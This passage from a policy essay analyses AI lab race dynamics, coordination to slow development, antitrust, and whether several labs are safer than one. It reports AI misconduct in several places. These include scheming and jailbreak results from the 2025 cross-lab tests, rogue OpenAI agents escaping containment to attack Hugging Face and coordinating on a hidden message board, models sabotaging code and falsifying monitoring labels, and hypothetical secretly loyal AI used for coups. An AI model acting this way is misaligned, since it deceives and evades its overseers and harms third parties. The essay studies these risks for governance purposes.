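Choi and colleagues also found that a rush is more likely when firms' technologies are similar. This is concerning because most current labs build on the transformer and have adopted reinforcement learning for their reasoning models. Waiting also works only for dangers that a rival can reveal without destroying everybody, such as a chatbot that gives strange answers.

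### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that labs calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people actually behave in a simplified race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology.

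In each round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a participant forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and participants who tied split the prize.

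A participant who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance of this was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe. In the 60% group, for instance, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The two main predictions the researchers registered in advance both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%, and a separate test of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants from 172 pairs.

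The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their opponents. In a level race, a participant who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Participants who began with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just chosen Safe, those who were one step behind had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe as those who were level. This difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds were slightly lower for those who were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm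 them. They also warn that the patterns do not prove cause and effect.

The experiment cannot show whether more labs are more dangerous, because every race had two participants. A setback also harmed only the person who suffered it. But the experiment does suggest one way that more rivals could increase risk. If people copy a careless rival, having more rivals makes it more likely that there is one to copy. If each rival independently has a 20% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless rises from 20% with one rival to 49% with three. OpenAI could respond similarly under the clause in its framework that lets it relax its safeguards after a careless rival's release.

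### Does cloud rivalry divide the pool or enlarge it?

Cloud rivalry probably does some of both, so no single model fits the industry well. In the short run, the pool of chips is nearly fixed because suppliers cannot expand quickly. When cloud companies bid against each other for this year's chips, they mostly move chips from one lab to another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result on fragmentation then applies, and dividing the chips among more labs makes the labs favour speed more.

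The pool of compute grows over several years, probably in part because cloud companies compete. Gan's model is closer to this because each lab has its own compute, so a fourth lab increases the industry's total by a third. But in the model, each lab's compute doubles every six months regardless of how many competitors it has, so the model leaves out any faster growth in compute caused by cloud rivalry.

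The two models also differ on whether extra compute makes AI safer. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows with time and with the share of compute that a lab gives to safety research, but a lab with twice as many chips and the same share learns no faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms use extra resources for safety, which is why cloud money can reduce risk in their model when there are few firms. The truth is probably in between, because some safety research, such as testing many versions of a model, needs a lot of chips, while understanding the results takes people and time.

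It is also uncertain how many labs cloud rivalry has added. The models count only labs with a real chance of winning, not every AI company. Without cloud investors, OpenAI or Anthropic might have fallen too far behind to be counted. If cloud money turned a two-lab race into a three-lab race, the probability of catastrophe would rise by 22 percentage points in Gan's main example. That figure depends on the assumed 75% and on no other investor being willing to fund the third lab.

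Cloud companies can also affect the reward for arriving first. In Gan's model, *k* is lower when customers can easily switch to a better AI model that comes out later. Halving *k* in a three-lab race reduces the catastrophe probability from 75% to 49%, slightly more than removing one of the labs would. Now that all three big clouds sell OpenAI's models alongside others, a business can change models without changing clouds, which should make a few months' lead less valuable. An exclusive deal like Microsoft's original contract with OpenAI has the opposite effect, because customers who want to switch to a rival's model may have to move their data and software too.

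## Can rival labs and their backers slow down together?

Rival labs could slow down together without a regulator, but only if they agree that racing is dangerous and can see what the others are doing. In September 2026 the heads of several labs said publicly that AI should advance more slowly, but neither of the agreements that labs signed that autumn limits how fast they can develop it. The cloud companies' stakes in the labs also give the cloud companies little reason or power to enforce a slowdown.

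### When pausing pays

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back by choice. Their model works as follows:

1. At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress.
2. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a steady speed, slower than racing. Neither firm can change that speed.
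3. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good.
4. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability grows.

Firms that stay level with the threshold are "pacing". They keep improving, but only as fast as safety does.

Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at a rate of 60% a year, and equal progress by its rival lowers it by 40%. If both race, each firm's profit grows by 20% a year. If safety advances at half of full speed and both firms keep pace with it, each firm's profit grows by 10%. Pacing therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by 10 percentage points but removes the danger, so both firms are better off pacing if the hazard from racing is above 10% a year.

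Either firm may still be unwilling to slow down alone. A leading firm that drops to half speed while its rival keeps racing gives up half of the 60%, or 30 percentage points of growth. Against a rival that always races, slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 30%.

The table applies the paper's formulas to this example, with a discount rate of 25% a year and a constant hazard above the threshold. The values are in years of current profit.

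| Yearly hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 20% | 4.0 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 40% | 2.2 | 6.7 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

At 20%, both firms would prefer to slow down, but each will race if it expects the other to race. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, but even that small loss is enough to deter it from slowing down.

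The threat of a permanent race can keep both firms at a slower pace. Each firm goes slowly as long as the other does, but if either speeds up, both race from then on. The threat is believable because a firm's best response to a rival that races is to race too.

Pacing is easier to sustain when racing is more dangerous, when safety advances faster and when firms are more patient. Faster safety research helps because firms give up less growth by keeping capability level with safety. Patience helps if the hazard increases as capability moves further ahead of safety, because the worst danger then comes later. But if firms expect each other to race and the hazard rises in proportion to capability's lead over safety, racing can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm's capability.

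The effect of cloud rivalry in this model depends on where the profits come from. If better AI mostly wins customers from the other firm, the two gain little when both race. In the example, raising the damage from a rival's progress from 40% to 50% lowers the hazard at which both prefer to pace, from 10% to 5%. If better AI mostly brings in new customers, as the growth of all three big clouds suggests, racing is more profitable for both, and it takes a higher hazard to make them stop.

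Firms also have to start pausing early enough. Systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so the longer safety takes to catch up, the greater the risk. With a 20% hazard, two equally capable firms in the example would pause only if they were less than about one year's full-speed progress ahead of safety, and would otherwise keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know where the threshold is and how dangerous crossing it would be. Real labs don't know either, and they disagree. A lab that estimates the hazard at 5% a year has no reason to slow down, even if its rival estimates it at 20%. But the firms in the model consider only their own lost profits. People who also cared about the harm a disaster would do to others would slow down more readily.

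### How secrecy undermines restraint

A firm can punish a rival for racing only after it finds out that the rival is racing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between when a firm develops a model internally and when it releases the model and others can see it. A firm can race in secret during that delay. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close, because both are then racing at the same speed.

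If the hazard is moderate, pacing lasts only when this delay is short enough. By the paper's formula, the two firms in the example above could tolerate a delay of about three and a half years at a 20% hazard, but only about eight months at 12%. Real delays can be nearly eight months long. Nadella, for example, saw GPT-4 the summer before its release.

The paper's remedy is to let outsiders see internal progress before release, for example by admitting an evaluator such as METR. Anthropic did this in 2026, though with heavy redactions, so its competitors learned that it was speeding up but little about how. That may be enough to keep a pact, since a rival needs to know only how fast a lab is moving.

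Cloud companies could also help monitor a slowdown, because they know how many of their chips each lab is using. Amazon and Microsoft both supply OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could notice a sudden increase in either lab's computing. But they can't tell from chip counts whether a lab is training a new model or serving customers, and a supplier that passed one lab's data to another would probably break its contracts.

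### One lab slowing alone

Gan used the model of three racing labs to test what one lab could achieve alone. In the model, if one lab nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of compute. The probability of catastrophe then falls from the assumed 75% to 57%, compared with 6% under a common rule.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three adopt that share |
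|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down partly because each now has a better chance of winning the prize, and so has more to lose from a catastrophe. But in this example they respond only to a large change, not to a slight slowdown by one lab. If the prize were smaller compared with the rest of a lab's value, they would speed up in response to a slight slowdown.

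A modest rule for all labs can do more than a near-total halt by one. Gan calculated that the best common rule delaying the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would lower the probability to 47%, compared with 57% when one lab almost stops.

Gan also found that a voluntary promise to follow the common pace would collapse, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful because the firms in their model can react to each other. The labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot punish a rival that cheats. Real labs can change their plans within months, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's approach, but only when the other labs notice the cheating in time.

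In Gan's model, labs would also slow down, even with no limit on speed, if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. In practice, labs would delay publication or keep some findings secret, and foreign competitors could use whatever the labs published. Open publication would also make dangerous techniques available to anyone with enough chips, a risk the model leaves out.

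### Advice from 2019

Three researchers then at OpenAI had considered how labs might come to trust one another seven years earlier. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described five things that make a company more likely to be careful when it would prefer that everyone were careful:

- It is confident that the others will be careful too.
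- It expects a large benefit if everyone is careful.
- It loses little if it is careful and the others are not.
- It gains little by being careless while the others are careful.
- It expects a bad result if everyone is careless.

A numerical example shows how these work together. Suppose a lab gets 10 if both it and its rival are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, the careful lab gets 0 and the careless one gets 8. If a lab thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 10*p* and being careless is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so the lab will be careful only if *p* is above two-thirds. If being the only careful lab were worth 2 instead of 0, for instance because customers paid more for a safer product, *p* would only have to be above one-half.

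Askell and colleagues recommended correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, doing research together, opening labs to outside scrutiny and rewarding high safety standards. Labs have made the most visible progress on scrutiny, by letting METR and government institutes test their models. Public agreement about the danger has also grown. Fudenberg and Koh cite a statement on pacing AI development signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies.

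Rewards for safety have lagged behind. The 2019 paper suggested early access to the newest computing power as one reward, and the cloud companies are well placed to offer it. But the known conditions of their deals with AI labs mostly concern spending and revenue.

The paper also cited OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Keeping the promise would end the race, but OpenAI would decide whether a competitor qualified. In 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic for customers, and since 2025 its safety policy has allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor is careless.

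### Does owning part of a rival soften competition?

Economists call it common ownership when one investor holds stakes in several competing firms. In theory this weakens competition, because an owner that takes profit from a company it partly owns loses some of its own money. An owner with a share *s* of a rival has a net gain of 1 − *s* for each unit of profit it takes from that rival.

Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and also competes with it through Gemini. Suppose a customer moves a contract from Claude to Gemini, which shifts $100 million of profit from Anthropic to Google. Google's share of Anthropic's profit falls by $13.4 million, so Google is $86.6 million better off overall. The stake weakens Google's reason to compete by about 13%, which is unlikely to change its plans for Gemini.

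The effect also works in only one direction. Anthropic owns no comparable share of Google, so it keeps all the profit it takes from Gemini.

Common ownership would matter more if the same investors owned similar shares of every lab. An investor with 10% of each of two labs gains nothing when one takes a customer from the other, and a catastrophe would destroy both investments. Such an investor should prefer that both labs slow down, much as Gan's common rule would require them to. Amazon, which has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, is closer to this position than a company with a stake in only one of them. But Amazon also sells the labs computing power, and it would lose some of those sales if slower research used fewer chips.

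An investor also needs a way to influence the lab. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but both companies have some bargaining power as suppliers and as sources of future funding. If one held back chips to slow Anthropic down, though, Anthropic could buy more from other suppliers.

Investors can achieve more through informal influence than through votes. Microsoft's offer to hire Sam Altman and his staff in 2023 probably helped him return to OpenAI, but Microsoft was protecting its access to the people and technology it had paid for. Nobody has published evidence that a cloud investor asked a lab to slow down for safety.

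The labs' cloud contracts may be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power even if it goes unused. It could slow its research and still pay these bills by using the spare chips to serve more customers. A pause would be much harder to afford if customers left for a rival's newer model.

Altman has suggested that shareholders could make caution harder. He said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it still faced some pressure from investors.

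### Amodei's request and Altman's reply

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies also had to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. He warned that commercial incentives could lead to a race to the bottom. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, and Fudenberg and Koh also count Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter.

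Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety and coordinate their pace. A waiver would allow companies to talk but would not require any of them to slow down. Its reach would also be limited, because there was nobody in Europe to ask for one, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

Altman promised that OpenAI would match a commitment by Anthropic on outside evaluators. He also said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that pacing did not mean stopping, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman*. OpenAI alone made this promise to slow down, and can withdraw it at any time. In Gan's model, such a promise achieves little by itself. The commitment on evaluators may be more useful, because it could help each company check what the other is doing.

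Critics doubted that the companies should be in charge of a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race, but observed that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. A leader can benefit from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing is harder on the leader, which holds back while its rival catches up. A fair test of Anthropic's proposal is whether the company would accept that version, though outsiders can't easily measure a lab's relative position.

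In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they still want safety talks under a different structure. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that are free to coordinate their pace could also use the talks to protect their profits. But the legal risk may still be real.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, within days of this exchange, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which could harm people who pay for chatbots, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They are suing under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition.

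*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the consumers built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordinating would require a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. These statements look like weak evidence of an agreement, because companies may slow down independently and Altman's remark can easily mean that OpenAI intended to act alone.

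The lawsuit may discourage the openness that a joint slowdown needs, though it does not oblige anyone to speed up or slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down together without signing anything, as long as they expect each other to hold back and can see that it is happening. Public statements help to create that expectation. The consumers have used those statements as evidence, so a company's lawyers might now advise it to say less about its plans.

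*AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could be enough for some kinds of cooperation. Gan notes that US law already allows certain joint research and standard-setting, by having courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to slow research would be riskier, since better products are one of the main things antitrust law is meant to encourage.

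### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both finance leading labs.

The accord is one page long. It asks each company for four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Basu reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. It contains no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Amodei called it only "a start". The day it was signed, OpenAI announced a range of products designed to make AI more capable and independent.

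In December the six companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make the accord more specific, but they concern safety checks and don't limit how fast each company develops AI.

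More safety research could still lower the risk. Gan calculated that if every lab raised the share of its compute used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the labs would also raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, because safer systems make speed less dangerous and therefore more attractive. With the same share for safety research and a common limit on speed, the probability would be about 4%.

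The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). It does not require anyone to slow down, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

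Experience in other industries suggests that voluntary schemes work better with a regulator behind them. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants for the industry, with Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation. One likely reason is that a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful penalties. The White House Accord leaves room for future laws, so Congress could add penalties later. Gan's labs would still have the same reason to race unless a law also limited speed.

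The accord's auditors could help with a slowdown even without such a law, if they told every lab how far the others had progressed internally. That would shorten the period in which a lab could race in secret. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results.

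## Apart from speed, are several labs safer than one?

Several labs are probably safer than one if the main danger is that a company or government uses AI to seize power, but one lab is probably safer if the main danger is an accident, a theft or a reckless release. Researchers have not settled which danger is greater. These effects are separate from the extra haste that most formal models predict when more labs compete.

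### Checks on those in charge

A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials who are willing to help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI more capable than the best human experts could remove this obstacle in several ways:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person.
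- The head of an AI company could build systems that seem to follow the law but secretly serve that person, and have them build the same loyalty into their successors.
- A small group could keep the best AI for hacking, planning and weapons design to itself.

Competition makes it harder for any one lab to gain too much power through its AI. A rival with equally good AI has a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty in a lab's model than an auditor with weaker tools. A government can buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no single developer controls all of it. Labs that compete for customers also have to sell good models soon after building them, which narrows the gap between what insiders and outsiders can do.

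A single project could achieve some of this through rules, such as a duty to sell access to its models. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that the project's leaders could later drop those rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive. This is a strong argument, because people trying to seize power are the least likely to respect a rule they can cancel.

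Forethought considers the risk of a coup "significantly higher" with only one leading project, but still serious with several. Power can also become concentrated inside a lab. Labs use new models internally for months before releasing them, which could become an enormous advantage if AI greatly speeds up research. A chief executive could also replace the researchers who might have raised the alarm. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely these scenarios are.

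Competition between cloud companies supports the protection that comes from having several labs. If one company owned all the large data centres, it could cut off any lab it disliked, so having several labs would offer much less protection.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with the models it was then using in ChatGPT.

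| OpenAI's test | How Claude compared with OpenAI's models |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicts with them | Best of all the models, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training | Generally worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts | Refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but invented more |
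| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving people to reach a hidden goal | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best; Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did poorly, as did o4-mini |

In one test, Opus 4 had to keep a password secret. It correctly identified a request as a trick in its written reasoning, but then included the password in its answer.

Anthropic's tests covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong). According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved most robustly. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful requests, including some about making drugs and biological weapons. Claude was more cautious, though it sometimes confirmed users' delusions, according to Briefly's summary of the article.

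The exercise gave each lab a check that it could not easily have done itself. OpenAI published results in which a competitor's models beat its own, which makes those results more credible than its usual claims about its products. Anthropic also tested models in unusual situations that OpenAI had not made a priority, such as ones where a model might act as a whistleblower. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that no single team could explore every useful idea for a test.

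However, the tests mostly confirmed known problems. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared. The comparisons were also uneven. For one test, OpenAI used prompts on Claude that people had found by searching for ways to defeat particular models, so Claude's good score may partly mean that nobody had looked for its weak points. Because both labs tested only public models, any dangerous flaw would already have reached customers.

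### Attempts to repeat the exercise

The two labs have not made these tests routine. Early in 2026 they discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, as The Information revealed in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to a summary by the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, each lab would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the labs dropped the deal for unknown reasons.

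Ehsan suggests two obstacles to having competitors test a lab's models. A competitor could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a technique called distillation. A written warning from a competitor would also make it easier to sue a lab that released the model anyway. Elon Musk said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". Fear of lawsuits could keep labs from agreeing to such tests, but it also makes the tests more useful, since a lab could not safely ignore the results.

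In July 2026 Musk proposed that leading labs review one another's models before release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. That would correct the biggest weakness of the 2025 exercise. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that by mid-September OpenAI had been discussing safety measures with the other two companies for several weeks, and that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies did not need an antitrust waiver to do so. The three also planned to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

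A standards body could spread good tests, but labs that certify one another may be too lenient. Ehsan warns that such an arrangement could keep smaller competitors out without making AI much safer.

A lab can also test a competitor's public models without an agreement. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes case studies from July 2026 in which models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud or falsified the labels used to monitor other AI. Organisations that build no leading models can do similar work, and could also test a single national project. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving outside evaluators a larger role, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about how advanced the science is and how independent the evaluators are. Competing labs are therefore useful testers, though not the only possible ones.

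### Staff who leave and methods that differ

When there are several labs, researchers who think theirs is reckless can move to another. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, complaining about its priorities, and went to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Managers who could lose their best people have a reason to listen to them. If there were only one project, these researchers would have to stay or give up working on the most advanced AI.

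Departures also have drawbacks. The lab then has fewer people who will object next time, and those who leave may start another competitor. Anthropic has published a lot of safety research, but its founders also added a strong competitor to the race when they left OpenAI.

Different labs also try different ways of making AI safe. In the 2025 tests, Claude often refused to answer when it might be wrong, while o3 answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic later put more than 300,000 questions about conflicting values to models from four labs and found that each lab's models had distinct priorities. If one method turns out to have a serious flaw, another lab may have a better one, but this helps only if the first failure is survivable and labs share what works.

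### More places for an accident to start

The clearest case so far of one lab's failure harming another company came in July 2026, when OpenAI lost control of its AI agents, which are models that can carry out a series of actions, such as writing and running code. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their hidden message board.

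These figures come from an investigation by METR (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days and focused on events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI released its own findings the same day as METR, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, yet it suffered the attack. This is a small example of the hazard externality in the formal models. A catastrophic failure would put everybody in Hugging Face's position, and each additional lab that runs dangerous tests would be another possible source of such a failure.

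The incident does not prove that one lab would be safer. A single project could have made the same mistakes, and if it were a secret government project, it might not have given METR access afterwards. Better security may not prevent a repeat. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test. If so, the number of dangerous tests may matter as much as the number of labs.

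### When the least cautious lab decides

If several labs can each release a dangerous technology, the one most optimistic about its safety decides for everyone whether it is released. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this "the unilateralist's curse" in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can happen even if all the labs mean well, because they will sometimes misjudge the danger, and the technology gets released if just one of them underestimates it badly.

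Suppose that releasing a certain model would be harmful, with a value of −1. Each lab estimates this value with a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. A single lab would then release it 16% of the time. If three labs judge independently and any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one releases it rises to 40%. With five labs, it is 58%.

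More labs also make it more likely that one of them releases a model that really is beneficial. The table shows how different rules perform in this example, for a release worth −1 and for one worth +1.

| Who decides | Chance of the harmful release | Chance of the beneficial release |
|---|---|---|
| One lab | 16% | 84% |
| Any of three labs | 40% | Over 99% |
| Any of three labs, but only if its estimate is above 0.59 | 16% | 96% |
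| Two of three labs must agree | 7% | 93% |

With the right rule, then, three labs make better decisions than one because they bring several independent opinions. The danger comes from letting each lab act on its own. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people who can act alone discuss their evidence first, set themselves a stricter standard, or defer to the group. They also describe the opposite problem, in which any member of a group can block a project, so the most pessimistic member stops something useful.

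Labs that compete for money will find this advice hard to follow, since a lab that holds back because the others disagree may lose customers to one that doesn't. The labs also differ widely in how careful they are. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A failing grade is most worrying at a lab whose models are powerful enough to do great harm, so the danger grows as less careful labs catch up.

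The curse applies mainly to decisions that nobody can reverse. A company can restrict a chatbot that runs on its own servers, as Microsoft did with Bing, but a lab that lets the public download a model cannot take back the copies.

### Stolen models

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Each lab has its own security systems, any of which could fail. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could also get more help from government security agencies.

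One project that held the world's best AI would attract more determined spies. Suppose each of three labs has a 5% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then about 14%. Merging the labs would reduce that chance only if the merged project's risk were below 14%. Forethought also notes that a merged project might have as many employees and buildings as the separate labs combined, and each would be a possible way in.

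Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China, which has skilled spies and would try harder. It also argues that the US government could provide or require strong security at several labs. That seems feasible with three or four labs but would be harder with many.

Using several cloud companies gives Anthropic bargaining power, but may also require it to protect its model weights on all their machines.

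### Three labs at 10% each

How much extra labs add to the risk of an accident depends on whether their failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each lab has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If there are three labs and their failures are independent, the chance that all three avoid a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 27%.

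At the other extreme, all three labs might share the same hidden flaw. Either all of them fail or none does, so the total risk stays at 10%. In the middle case in the table, a shared flaw has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each lab's own mistakes bring its individual risk up to 10%.

| Illustrative case | Risk of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One lab | 10% |
| Three labs, fully shared failures | 10% |
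| Three labs, partly shared failures | 19% |
| Three labs, independent failures | 27% |

Three independent labs are safer than one only if having competitors cuts each lab's risk by roughly two-thirds, from 10% to below about 3.5%. Mutual testing and freedom to change jobs would have to be very effective to achieve that. The 2025 exercise mostly found problems that the labs already knew about, so it gives little reason to expect such a large reduction.

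However, the calculation assumes that a single lab would be no riskier than each of the three. A merged lab with three times the staff and chips might run three times as many dangerous experiments. Its risk could then also be close to 27%, so the merger would not have reduced the overall risk.

Independence also helps when labs check one another. Suppose each lab has a 10% chance of missing a hidden loyalty in a military AI system. If three labs examine the system independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.1%. If they all have the same blind spot, the chance is still 10%. So independence makes a group of labs more prone to accidents, but also better at catching a dangerous system before anyone uses it.

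### How independent are the labs?

The labs' methods are similar enough that some failures would probably affect them all. In April 2024 Anthropic published a jailbreak that worked on most large language models, including its own and many of its competitors'. Labs can also fail together because they use the same contractor. Mistakes by one contractor, Irregular, left both Anthropic's and Meta's test systems open to the internet.

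There is also evidence that the labs differ. The 2025 tests found different weaknesses in Claude and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's comparison of four labs found different priorities. The middle row of the table therefore seems more realistic than either extreme, but nobody has measured how strongly catastrophic failures would be correlated across labs. Tests of current models may also be a poor guide, because a flaw that appears only in much more capable AI could affect every lab that uses the same methods.

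Labs also share chip suppliers and cloud companies. A shortage of memory chips can delay several labs at once, but it does not make their models behave dangerously in the same way. A security failure at a cloud company is more worrying because Amazon and Microsoft each supply both OpenAI and Anthropic, so an intruder at either company might be able to reach both labs' models.

Shared investors matter most for the concentration of power. Ehsan reports that Microsoft and Amazon hold stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in a single quarter of 2026. Neither company controls both labs. But if one investor gained control of two labs, those labs would be much less of a check on each other than two independent labs would be.

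### Merging the American labs while foreign rivals remain

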